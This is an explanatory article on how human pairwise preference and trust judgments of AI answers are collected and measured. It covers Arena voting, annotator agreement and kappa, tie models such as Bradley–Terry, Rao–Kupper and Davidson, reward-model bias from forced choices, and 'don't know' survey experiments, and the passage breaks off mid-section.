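# Pairwise preference judgments and trust judgments as measures of AI answer quality, and why annotators disagree

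## The two questions and how agreement is measured

Developers and researchers measure the quality of an AI system's answers largely by asking people. Usually a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, which is called a pairwise preference judgment. Some studies instead ask for a trust judgment, in which the person says which answer they believe and would rely on. The people who make these judgments are called annotators, whether they are paid workers, volunteers or experts. Their preference judgments decide public rankings of AI models and serve as training data for new ones.

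### One pair of answers, two questions

Suppose the prompt is "On what date did people first land on the Moon?" Answer A is "20 July 1969." Answer B is "Humanity first reached the lunar surface on 16 July 1969, when Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin set the module Eagle down in the Sea of Tranquility while Michael Collins stayed in orbit." B is a fluent but wrong answer. It is better written than A, and its only error, giving the date the rocket left Florida as the landing date, is easy to miss.

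An annotator could meet this pair on Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one, with "tie" and "both are bad" buttons for anyone who is unsure. The current instruction on Arena's *How It Works* page is to decide "which answer best fits your needs". Arena's November 2026 help page, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, has the plainer "Vote on which response you prefer". Both wordings let voters decide what matters in an answer. Someone settling a quiz needs only the date, while someone preparing a school talk may want the names and places in B. Neither wording includes a request to check the facts.

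Paid annotators usually get more guidance. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons for NVIDIA. Their annotators chose among six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or replied "Neither response is valid", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. Under the guidelines, overall helpfulness came first, followed by correctness and completeness, then coherence and clarity. Length and complexity of language mattered mainly when the answers were otherwise equal.

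When judging correctness, annotators had to weigh errors by their impact rather than count them. The guidelines give the example of a question about who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. One answer correctly gives Spain as the winner but has the wrong day and city, while the other has the right day and city but gives England as the winner. The first answer should rank higher despite having more errors, because the user asked who won.

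By that rule, A should beat B in the Moon example because the user asked only for the date. If the prompt were "Tell me about the first Moon landing", the same wrong date would be one error in an otherwise informative reply. A careful annotator could then prefer B while knowing that the date is wrong, so a vote for B doesn't prove that the annotator believed B.

For the trust task, *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) showed people two answers in random order and asked, "Which response do you trust more?" People replied on a five-point scale and explained their choice in a comment. This question directs attention to accuracy, so the extra detail in B should count only so far as it bears on whether B is true. But the question gives annotators no new way to judge accuracy. An annotator who knows the date, or looks it up, will trust A on this point. An annotator who does neither can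 judge only from the text, and may well take the names and places in B as signs that its writer knew the subject.

### Preference, usefulness, trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Overall preference is the broadest of these notions. It is a judgment of everything the annotator cares about in the two answers, weighted as the annotator chooses or the guidelines specify.

Usefulness is a narrower concept, which Łajewska and Balog describe as an answer's immediate utility for a task, depending on things like clarity, format and relevance. They contrast it with trust, the user's belief that the information is credible and factually correct. For example, a reader can find a summary useful for a quick overview but not trust it enough to base an important decision on it.

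Trust is a state of the annotator, while trustworthiness is whether the answer deserves belief. A is right and the date in B is wrong, whatever readers believe. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust, warns that self-reported trust can be an inaccurate measure because users may misperceive how trustworthy a system is.

Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a user's broad impression of an AI system. A trust judgment between two answers is a narrower belief about a particular text, so findings about one may not apply to the other.

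Finally, reliance is a behaviour. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions. The physician may do so with little or no trust, for instance if no better source is available. Greater trust also does not always lead to greater reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2003 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and others in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

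Scharowski and colleagues argue that researchers often blur this distinction, giving two examples. In one study, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the researchers defined trust as the share of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. Explanations raised "trust" by this measure. In another study, about an algorithm for university admissions, the researchers measured trust with a questionnaire and found that explanations left it unchanged. The results are compatible because the first study measured reliance and the second measured an attitude.

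One more direct measure of reliance is the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice. Someone who guesses a price of 100 euros, sees an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. The weight doesn't measure whether the person should have followed the advice. Raees and Papangelis call accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Copying "16 July" into a school talk is over-reliance on B, while rejecting A because it looks too curt to be right is under-reliance.

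A trust judgment, in the sense used here, is a judgment about whether a sentence is true, and believing a sentence requires no relationship with its source. Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in machines at all, because they think trust involves the possibility of betrayal. An object cannot betray anyone, so in their view people can only rely on it. This objection has some force against talk of trusting a system as one trusts a friend, but it hardly applies to trust judgments.

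The trust question measures what annotators say they believe, and perhaps what they expect to do. To measure what they actually do, a researcher has to give them a decision to make and observe what they choose.

### What the judgments are for

Public rankings are the most visible use of pairwise votes. Chiang and colleagues chose these votes over absolute scores because it is hard to hold a large crowd of users to one grading standard, and comparing two answers doesn't require one. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site counts only votes that people cast before they learn the models' names, and it computes its rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns wins and losses into strength scores.

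Developers also use preference judgments to train reward models, which learn from many such judgments to score answers. They then use the scores to train an AI system towards answers that people would pick. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this method, notes that even when annotators grade the strength of their preference, developers often record only a win or loss before training. The textbook also notes that the winning answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, because it only has to be better than the alternative. A pair can be useful for training even if both answers are wrong.

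Companies run product tests in much the same format. Lambert shows a ChatGPT screen where the user has to choose between two answers from different test versions, and notes that such data may be used for training or only to compare versions. Arena runs such tests as a service. Developers put unreleased models on its site under codenames to see which variant does best, and Arena makes money by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses.

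Arena voters and HelpSteer3 annotators don't have to say which answer they believe. If enough people pick answers like B, the model that wrote them rises in the ranking, and a reward model trained on those choices will tend to score similar answers higher. No one can tell from the votes alone whether people missed the error or saw it and preferred B anyway.

### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same response. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs of answers, and each pair has a plain answer and a polished one. Both pick the polished answer in 50 pairs and the plain one in 30. They disagree on the other 20, and each annotator picks the polished answer in ten of those. Their raw agreement is 80%.

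Some of that agreement would arise even if neither annotator had read a word. Each of them picked the polished answer 60 times in 100. Two people who chose at random at that rate would both land on "polished" in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs and both on "plain" in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they would agree in 52% of pairs by luck. Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

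kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two annotators, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58, so they achieved a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means the annotators agreed less often than expected by chance.

The correction has a strange effect when nearly all responses fall into one category. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which tests whether AI assistants set aside a user's remembered preference when they should, provides an example. Its annotators were checking test material rather than choosing the better of two answers, but the arithmetic is the same. Two annotators judged whether the request in each of 400 situations was natural and answerable. One accepted 397 and the other 394. None of the three situations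 the first annotator rejected was among the six the second rejected, so they disagreed on nine situations and agreed on 391, or 97.75%.

If two people accept 99.25% and 98.5% of items at random, their expected chance agreement is 97.77% (0.9925 × 0.985 for items both accept, plus 0.0075 × 0.015 for items both reject). Observed agreement is slightly lower, so kappa is −0.010.

The result turns entirely on the handful of rejections. Had the first annotator's three rejections been among the second's six, raw agreement would have risen by only a point and a half, to 99.25%, but kappa would have jumped to 0.66. The other judgments that Lu and colleagues collected from the same two people show how loosely the two measures can be connected:

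| What the annotators judged | Judgments | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the preference applies in the situation | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Whether the preference is still valid | 400 | 100% | undefined |
| Whether the request is natural and answerable | 400 | 97.75% | −0.010 |
| Whether the two situations form a properly controlled pair | 200 | 99.5% | 0.000 |
| Whether a suggested reply is acceptable | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

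The row with the lowest raw agreement in the table has the second-highest kappa, because the annotators accepted some replies and rejected many others, which made them less likely to agree by chance. When asked whether the preference was still valid, both annotators said yes all 400 times. Kappa is undefined here because chance agreement is 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Statisticians have long known about this problem, which *Measuring agreement among several raters* calls the kappa paradox. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* compares kappa with alternatives, such as the AC1 index, that stay close to raw agreement in lopsided cases like these. But changing the statistic can't make up for having so few rejections. The two PairPref annotators agreed that almost every request was fine. They showed no sign of agreeing on which ones were not, but they made only nine rejections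 between them, too few to reveal much about whether they could agree. High raw agreement can hide complete disagreement about rejections, which are the judgments that matter when annotators are meant to catch rare errors.

Agreement figures also depend on which items are included in the calculation. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which penalises a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" far more than one between neighbouring grades. They computed it after filtering the data. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments closest to one another. They dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart or if any annotator had called both answers invalid. They credit the high kappa partly to this filtering. The figure describes how consistent the finished dataset is, which is what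 someone training a reward model needs to know, rather than how often two annotators agree when they first look at a pair.

### Agreement with each other and agreement with the facts

None of these numbers measures whether the annotators are right. If two people both miss the wrong date in B and say they trust B more, they agree perfectly. Finding the mistake requires ground truth, an independently known fact about which answer is correct or better. For the Moon landing, the mission records provide it.

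Annotators can agree often without being accurate. Suppose every pair has one correct answer, and each annotator independently picks it with probability p. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement is therefore 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% whether annotators are right nine times in ten or wrong nine times in ten. Real annotators are not independent, since they read the same text. If a polished style misleads one of them, it will probably mislead others, which raises agreement without making anyone more accurate.

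Annotators can also disagree with a reference label because the label is wrong. In PairPref, each pair of situations has a label for which one calls for using the preference. Both annotators saw a contrast in 196 of 200 pairs (98%), but the contrast matched the label in only 180 (90%). In the other 16, both annotators said the opposite. Lu and colleagues had revised the situations in 107 of the pairs before the annotators saw them, and all 93 unrevised pairs matched their labels. Most likely, some revisions reversed the meaning of the pair and left the old label in place.

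Many prompts have no ground truth. Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, and two attentive readers can disagree without either being wrong. Low agreement on such a pair may reflect taste, but when annotators disagree about the date of the Moon landing, at least one of them is wrong. A preference judgment on answers A and B involves both kinds of question, because the date has a right answer but the value of the extra detail does not.

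## Theory: what a choice, a tie and an undecided response record

The formulas that turn votes on AI answers into scores come from experiments on things like lifted weights, handwriting and food. The formulas start from the fact that someone who sees the same pair twice may choose differently the second time. This inconsistency is useful because people reverse themselves more often when the two things are close in quality.

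### Thurstone's comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), supposed that a specimen, such as a sample of handwriting, makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. The impressions scatter around a most common value. A person comparing two specimens picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the specimens are far apart in quality, the better one nearly always wins, and if they are close, the scatter often reverses the order. The share of wins therefore measures the distance between them:

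S₁ − S₂ = x × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the widths of their scatter. The share of wins determines x, which is 0 for 50% and about 0.61 for 73%. The correlation r is positive if a judge's generous mood raises both impressions, and negative if a fine specimen makes the other look worse. In the simplest version, the two widths are equal and the scatters are uncorrelated, so the distance is 1.414 × x. An answer that wins 73% of comparisons then lies about 0.87 units above the other answer, where one unit is the width of a single answer's scatter.

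Equal vote shares need not mean equal gaps in quality, because impressions of some answers vary more than impressions of others. In an example from Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, specimen B beats A in 71% of comparisons and C beats B in 71%, but the distance from B to C is 1.5 times the distance from A to B because impressions of C vary more. Impressions of a long answer on an unfamiliar subject probably vary more than impressions of a bare date.

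Thurstone's law has conditions that votes on AI answers often fail to meet. It requires researchers to first specify an attribute that each item has more or less of, but Arena lets its voters choose the attribute. Thurstone derived the law for one observer judging the same pair many times, and thought it safe to extend it to a group unless prejudices for or against particular elements split the group. Different needs split voters in much the same way.

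His law also allowed no "equal" judgments. He assumed that any perceived difference produces a choice, but admitted that this was probably not quite correct for very small differences.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a strength, α, and proposed that

P(A beats B) = α_A / (α_A + α_B)

An answer with a strength of 2.72 beats one with a strength of 1 in 73% of comparisons. The same formula in terms of log strengths, r = log α, is

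P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so only the difference between the two log strengths matters. Here that difference is 1. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, notes that Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the formula for chess in 1929. It is also very close to Thurstone's simplest version, with a logistic curve in place of the normal one, and Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in practice.

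The formula does not specify where the randomness comes from. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives it by assuming that each annotator is perfectly consistent but has a personal bias for or against each answer. The result is the Bradley–Terry formula if the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution across annotators, and Thurstone's if they follow a normal distribution. The same formulas also result if the randomness lies within each person. A 73% share for A could come from a crowd in which 73% of people firmly prefer A, or from one in which everyone picks A about 73% of the time. Distinguishing the two requires repeated judgments by the same people.

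Bradley and Terry's own data show how much a pooled strength can hide. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times, so each judge met each diet in ten comparisons:

| | Diet 1 | Diet 2 | Diet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins with judge 1 (of 10) | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Wins with judge 2 (of 10) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Pooled wins (of 20) | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The pooled wins are close to the ten each that three equally good diets would get, and a statistical test on them shows no sign of a difference. A separate test for disagreement between the judges gives a result that would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The judges had clear and conflicting tastes, which average out in the pooled strengths.

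Rankings and reward models apply the formula to very different amounts of data. Sun and colleagues count 1.7 million votes for 130 models on Arena, or about 26,000 comparisons per model. In training data for a reward model, an answer typically appears in a single comparison. One vote is weak evidence of an answer's strength, so the reward model has to learn which features of a text go with winning and predict strengths from those.

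### Two ways of admitting ties

*Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments*, a thesis on the statistics of such tests, notes that judges are often unable to express a real preference. A researcher could keep showing a judge the same pair until the judge decides. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025) considers this approach for images that judges see for only a few seconds, but it would probably help little when a judge has already read two answers carefully.

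Another approach is to discard the ties. Bradley cites a 1952 proof that this gives the most powerful test of whether one item is better than another. But he adds that someone estimating a product's likely market share surely has to treat ties differently, because customers without a preference also buy products.

P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper proposed a threshold in 1967. In their model, an annotator has a noisy impression of the difference between two answers and votes only if the impression exceeds a certain size, log θ, in one direction or the other. Anything smaller is a tie:

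P(A) = α_A / (α_A + θα_B)

P(B) = α_B / (θα_A + α_B)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A) − P(B)

When θ is 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. A larger θ means that annotators need to perceive a larger difference before they choose. The model therefore drops the assumption, which Thurstone doubted, that even a very small perceived difference must produce a choice.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 has no threshold. It gives the tie a weight of its own beside the two strengths:

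A wins : B wins : tie = α_A : α_B : δ√(α_A α_B)

The parameter δ sets how common ties are. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) sets out the model's main properties. Ties are most likely between equally strong items, where their probability is δ/(2 + δ). Among decisive votes, A's share is α_A/(α_A + α_B), as in Bradley–Terry. If every pair of items is compared equally often, ranking the items by estimated strength gives the same order as awarding two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of δ.

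Bradley considered the choice between the two models a matter of intuitive appeal because both give very similar results in applications. That is reasonable for one set of votes on one question, but the models differ more when one question produces far more ties than another.

### The same advantage at two tie rates

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, use Davidson's model for votes on chatbots, in this form:

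p(A) = e^η / Z

p(tie) = ν / Z

p(B) = e^−η / Z

Z is the sum of the three numerators, so the probabilities add up to 1. A's advantage, η, is half the difference between the two log strengths, and ν is the same parameter as Davidson's δ. When the two answers are equally strong, η is 0 and ties make up ν/(2 + ν) of responses. A ν of 0.222 gives 10% ties, the rate Petrova and colleagues measured for an overall verdict. A ν of 3.71 gives 65%, the rate they measured for a question about trust, ethics and safety.

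Now let A be moderately better, with η = 0.5. The table shows the expected responses under Davidson's model and under Rao and Kupper's, with the same strengths and the same tie rates for equally strong answers. A win scores 1 and a tie scores 0.5, as in Petrova and colleagues' work.

| Model | Ties between equal answers | Votes for A | Ties | Votes for B | A's share of decisive votes | A's score |
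|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 10% | 67% | 9% | 24% | 73% | 0.71 |
| Davidson | 65% | 28% | 62% | 10% | 73% | 0.59 |
| Rao–Kupper | 10% | 69% | 8% | 23% | 75% | 0.73 |
| Rao–Kupper | 65% | 37% | 56% | 7% | 83% | 0.65 |

In the two Davidson rows, A has the same advantage and wins the same 73% of decisive votes, but its score falls from 0.71 to 0.59. The score depends on both how strongly people lean towards A and how willing they are to choose. So if a chatbot scores 0.71 on overall preference and 0.59 on trust, its advantage may be the same on both questions, with more people declining to name a winner on trust. Comparing scores from two questions therefore requires the tie rates as well.

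At the higher tie rate, only 38% of responses are decisive, compared with 91% at the lower rate, so a researcher needs about 2.4 times as many responses to estimate an answer's share of decisive votes with the same precision.

A's share of decisive votes also stays constant only because Davidson's model assumes it does. In Rao and Kupper's threshold model, annotators record ties on close calls and vote on clearer ones, so A's share rises from 75% to 83% as ties become more common. The two models' predictions differ even more for lopsided pairs. If η is 2 and equal answers would tie 65% of the time, Davidson's model predicts 33% ties and Rao and Kupper's only 8%. An experiment could test these predictions by having annotators judge the same pairs with and without a tie option.

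Neither model represents the absolute quality of the answers. If both answers improve by the same amount, the difference between their log strengths stays the same, and so does every probability. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of terrible ones can therefore produce the same pattern of votes and ties.

### Six reasons for not choosing

An annotator who doesn't pick a winner may have any of at least six reasons.

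The answers may be equally good, as when one dates the Moon landing "20 July 1969" and the other "July 20, 1969". Or they may differ by too little to notice. One of two long summaries may be slightly clearer, but someone who reads each only once won't see it.

Both answers may be good enough. Someone who only wants the date, and finds it in both, may not care that one is better written. It is also possible that neither answer is good enough. If one wrongly puts the landing in 1968 and the other in 1959, an annotator can see which is closer and still have no use for either.

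The answers may also have different strengths that the annotator cannot compare. If one answer for a school talk is short and exact and the other is vivid but loosely organised, an annotator may see these differences clearly and still find no way to weigh exactness against vividness. Finally, the annotator may know too little to judge. If two answers give different dates and the annotator doesn't know the right one, one answer may be much better without the annotator being able to tell.

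Rao and Kupper's threshold describes a difference too small to notice. Equal answers also fit both tie models, because both make ties most likely when strengths are equal. "Good enough" depends on a standard that each answer meets or fails separately, so a model needs an acceptance threshold for each answer to represent a response such as "both are bad". Lack of knowledge depends on both the annotator and the subject, because the same person may be able to judge a recipe but not a tax rule, so a single ν for a whole question cannot capture it.

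The available options determine which of these reasons an annotator can report:

| Option | Reasons it admits, read literally | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | None | Whether the annotator had a preference |
| "Tie" | Equal quality; a difference too small to notice | Whether the answers are good or bad |
| "Both are bad" | Neither good enough | Which answer is less bad |
| "Both high quality" | Both good enough | Which answer is better |
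| "I can't decide" | Strengths that cannot be compared; too little knowledge; perhaps a difference too small to notice | Which of these applies, and how good the answers are |
| "I don't know" | Mainly too little knowledge | How good the answers are |

These literal readings hold only if the annotator has a suitable alternative. When "tie" is the only way to avoid picking a winner, annotators have to use it for all six reasons. On a site with "tie" and "both are bad", a visitor who doesn't know which date is right can call it a tie, guess or leave without voting. Adding "I don't know" would probably remove some ties and some guesses, even if the answers stayed the same.

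The labels also overlap. Two equally wrong answers fit both "tie" and "both bad", but an annotator can choose only one. When two answers are both high quality but one is clearly better, the label "both high quality" hides a preference the annotator would readily have stated. A non-decisive response is therefore not always evidence that the answers are close in quality.

### Indifference and incomplete preference

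Strengths that cannot be compared are the hardest of the six to tell from a tie. Economic theory usually assumes that preferences are complete, so a person either prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. The economist Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without this assumption in 1962, called it perhaps the most questionable standard axiom. Someone with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options without regarding them as equally good.

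Philosophers distinguish the two by making a small improvement to one option. In the school talk example, an annotator can't say whether the short, exact answer (C) or the vivid one (D) is better. An editor then removes a repeated sentence from D, and the annotator agrees that the new version, D+, is better than D. If C and D had been equally good, D+ would also be better than C. So an annotator who still can't choose between C and D+ was not indifferent between C and D.

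Philosophers disagree about how C and D compare, given that they are not equal. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Ruth Chang has argued that such options can still be compared and are "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. John Broome has argued that such comparisons are vague, so it is indeterminate which option is better. On all three accounts, an annotator who presses a button that means "equal" misreports how the options compare.

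A difference too small to notice can produce the same pattern, which weakens the test. R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, pointed out in 1956 that unnoticeable differences can add up to a noticeable one. Nobody can taste a tiny addition of sugar to a cup of coffee, but anyone can taste enough of them together. Suppose an annotator notices only gaps of more than one point, and D is worth 0, C is worth 0.5 and D+ is worth 1.2. The annotator sees that D+ beats D but can't separate C from either, although all three lie on a single scale.

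A second noticeable improvement solves this. If the annotator can't separate C from D, then C is at most one threshold above D. Two noticeable improvements raise D by more than two thresholds, which puts it noticeably above C. An annotator who still can't choose must have some other reason. Real annotators' judgments are noisy and their thresholds vary, so an experiment would need repeated judgments.

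An annotator who doesn't know which of two dates is right may remain undecided however much an editor polishes one of the answers. The researcher can test whether missing knowledge is the cause by supplying the correct date. If the annotator then chooses, it was, and if not, the difficulty was probably in comparing the answers.

A single vote can't distinguish indifference from indecisiveness. The economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok showed in 2006 that choices can in principle do so, but their method requires seeing what a person chooses from many different sets of options. Arena voters usually judge a pair only once.

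The Bradley–Terry, Rao–Kupper and Davidson models all give each answer a single number, its strength. Of any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal, so none of these models can represent an incomplete preference. If annotators keep calling C and D a tie, and C and D+ a tie, but vote for D+ over D, the ties pull all three strengths together while the votes push D and D+ apart. The fitted strengths will be a compromise that doesn't match the annotators' preferences.

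### What forced choices do to a reward model

Conventional datasets for training reward models contain no ties, because annotators have to pick one of the two answers. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, give an example from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset published by Anthropic. A user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. Both answers contain a question, one about what kind of running the user is interested in and the other about what kind of program the user is looking for. The dataset records the first answer as the winner.

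Liu and colleagues work out how such choices distort the learned scores. They assume that annotators really behave as in Rao and Kupper's model and would call some pairs ties if they could. They also assume that annotators who have to choose on a tied pair pick each answer half the time. The recorded share of votes for A is then

q = P(A) + ½ P(tie)

A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula learns whatever difference in score would produce the share q. If d is the true difference, solving for the learned one gives

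learned difference = d + log[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^−d) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^−d)]

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to d, so the learned difference is closer to zero than the true one, and the reward model underestimates how strongly people prefer the better answer. The error is at most log[(1 + θ²)/2θ].

Its size depends heavily on the tie rate. With a true difference of 1, as in the Rao–Kupper rows of the table above, the reward model learns 0.99 if equal answers tie 10% of the time and 0.60 if they tie 65% of the time. With a true difference of 3 and the higher tie rate, it learns about 2.2. That loss is larger in absolute terms but smaller as a proportion, so the proportional loss is greatest for close pairs.

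The share q is also the score when a tie counts as half a win, so choosing at random on tied pairs has the same average effect as allowing ties and then splitting each one between the two answers. The effect is stronger under Davidson's model, where A's score of 0.59 at the higher tie rate corresponds to a learned difference of only 0.35, when the true difference is 1.

The shrinkage matters for some uses and not others. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to put answers in the right order. The learned difference in Liu and colleagues' formula always rises with the true one, so shrinkage doesn't change which of two answers a developer would pick as better. But many developers train an AI system to maximise its score minus a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and if score differences shrink, the penalty counts for more. A developer can reduce the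 penalty to compensate, but no single adjustment is right for every pair, because small differences shrink by a larger proportion than large ones.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the mathematical argument. In a simulation where Liu and colleagues knew the true scores, ignoring ties increased the average error by only 0.02 to 0.04. They then applied a correction based on their formula to HH-RLHF. With θ set to 5, a very small language model matched the recorded choices on test pairs 60% of the time, up from 53% without the correction. A larger model trained with the correction beat one trained without it in 56% of decided comparisons according to one AI judge and 54% according to another.

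A θ of 5 means that equally good answers tie two-thirds of the time. Liu and colleagues asked two AI models to mark the ties in HH-RLHF, which has more than 160,000 pairs. One marked 847 and the other 3,553, or about 2% at most. These figures are hard to reconcile with so large a θ unless the answers in most pairs are very unequal. The correction may have helped for some reason other than recovering people's actual preferences. Liu and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that they had no ties labelled by people.

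The assumption of random picks is more doubtful still. It is plausible for the two questions about running, but much less so when annotators know too little to judge, because they will probably look for some other reason to choose, such as better writing. In the Moon landing pair from the previous section, A has the right date and B is fluent but wrong. Suppose that responses follow the second Davidson row of the table, so that with a tie option 28% of annotators choose A, 10% choose B and 62% call it a tie. If 70% of those who call it a tie would pick B when forced to choose, A gets about 46% of the forced-choice votes. A reward model trained on those votes would learn to score B higher, although 73% of annotators with a preference choose A.

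## Experiments that change the options offered to annotators

Liu and colleagues' correction for missing ties assumes that annotators who see no winner pick one at random when they have to choose. Survey researchers have studied much the same situation for decades by asking people identical questions with and without a "don't know" option. Their results apply to AI answers only by analogy, because giving an opinion on a tax is different from comparing two texts. But their experiments are large and randomised, and they directly test what people do when an option is removed.

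### "Don't know" in opinion surveys

The political scientist Philip Converse gave the classic reason for offering a "don't know" option in a 1964 essay, which drew on interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. On one question, about leaving electric power and housing to private business, the answers looked as if some people held a firm view and everyone else replied at random. Converse concluded that many people had no opinion and made one up because an interviewer had asked. If such answers are common, a "don't know" option improves the data by removing them.

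The psychologist Jon Krosnick argued that the "no opinion" option also attracts people who have an opinion but don't want to do the work of forming an answer. He called this satisficing, which means settling for a response that is just good enough. Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002), in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, compared the two explanations using nine experiments in three household surveys. People with the least education chose the option most often, which fits either explanation, since they may also know less about policy. People also chose it more often late in the questionnaire, which favours satisficing. So does the finding that leaving the option out did not make answers less consistent over time, because consistency should have fallen if people without opinions had been making them up.

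Those interviews took place around 1990, in person or by telephone. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, ran a similar test online with 4,810 American adults. They asked participants whether they supported or opposed eight policies, on subjects such as abortion and the minimum wage, and gave a random half a "don't know" option as well. Both groups could skip any question.

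Without a "don't know" option, people skipped 10 of 19,240 questions. With it, they answered "don't know" or skipped 2,868 times (15%), so a skip button is no substitute for the option. The rate was 38.5% for the estate tax and 20% for capital gains tax, but only about 6% to 13% for the other six subjects. Elkjær and Wlezien later repeated three of the questions and switched which participants had the option. One participant, who had said "don't know" about the estate tax and then had to take a side, wrote to them that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

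Offering "don't know" lowered average support for the policies from 67.3% to 58.8% of everyone asked, and on three questions a majority disappeared. Among people who took a side, the balance hardly changed. If people who would have said "don't know" answered at random when forced to choose, offering that option should have moved the balance away from an even split, but the average shift was only one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

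That average supports Krosnick, but it combines people who know very different amounts about politics. The survey included five factual questions about politics. Among people who got at most one right, support for a new infrastructure law was 5.6 points higher when "don't know" was available, while among those who got four or five right it barely changed. The low-knowledge group split almost evenly on the estate tax when they had to take a side, but when they could answer "don't know", only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. Low-knowledge respondents' answers shifted in this way on five of the eight questions, although not all of the shifts were statistically reliable.

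Random picking alone does not easily explain the estate tax result. If people with an opinion split 39 to 61 and everyone else picked at random, about nine in ten people in the low-knowledge group would have to be picking at random to bring the total to 49%. Only 38.5% of all participants said "don't know" about this tax, although the share was presumably higher among people with little knowledge. The ten-point shift is an imprecise estimate, and the true shift may be smaller. Undecided people may also have leaned towards keeping the tax when pressed, in which case a correction that assumes random picks would miss the lean.

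People who took a side when they could have said "don't know" were also more confident in their answers than people who weren't offered that option, by 0.2 standard deviations on average and 0.6 on the estate tax. Elkjær and Wlezien take this as support for the view that the option helps reveal true preferences. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because average confidence rises whenever the least confident people drop out, even if some of them had weak but real opinions.

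The two explanations therefore seem to apply to different people. The option removes empty answers from people who know little about an obscure subject, but it also loses usable answers from people who know enough to reply. If annotators of AI answers behave similarly, forcing a choice does little harm when the prompt asks for a recipe, and more when two answers give conflicting tax rules and the annotator knows neither rule.

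### "No preference" in product tests

Taste tests resemble pairwise preference judgments more closely than polls do, because a person tries two samples and names the better one. Unlike pollsters, food scientists can also offer the same product twice, so that any preference can't reflect a real difference between the samples. Michael O'Mahony and others ran tests with these identical samples, known as placebo pairs, using foods such as potato chips, orange juice and cookies. Most people named a favourite even though they could have answered "no preference".

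Satisficing predicts that people who want to save effort will use an opt-out too often, but these tasters used it too rarely. They may have assumed that anyone serving two samples expects them to differ, or the second sip may really have tasted different from the first. Either way, offering the option removes only some of the meaningless choices.

A researcher could run a similar check on AI answers. Annotators would notice if the two texts were identical, so the researcher could use two versions that state the same facts in slightly different words. The share of annotators who pick a winner would give a rough upper limit on how many choices aren't based on anything in the answers, because some annotators may prefer one wording.

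### Letting annotators mark every defensible answer

A "don't know" option helps annotators who have no answer to give, but to other annotators more than one option seems right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine what happens to the judgments of this second group in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They focus on AI judges, which rate answers in place of people. Developers usually pick the judge whose ratings most often match human ones.

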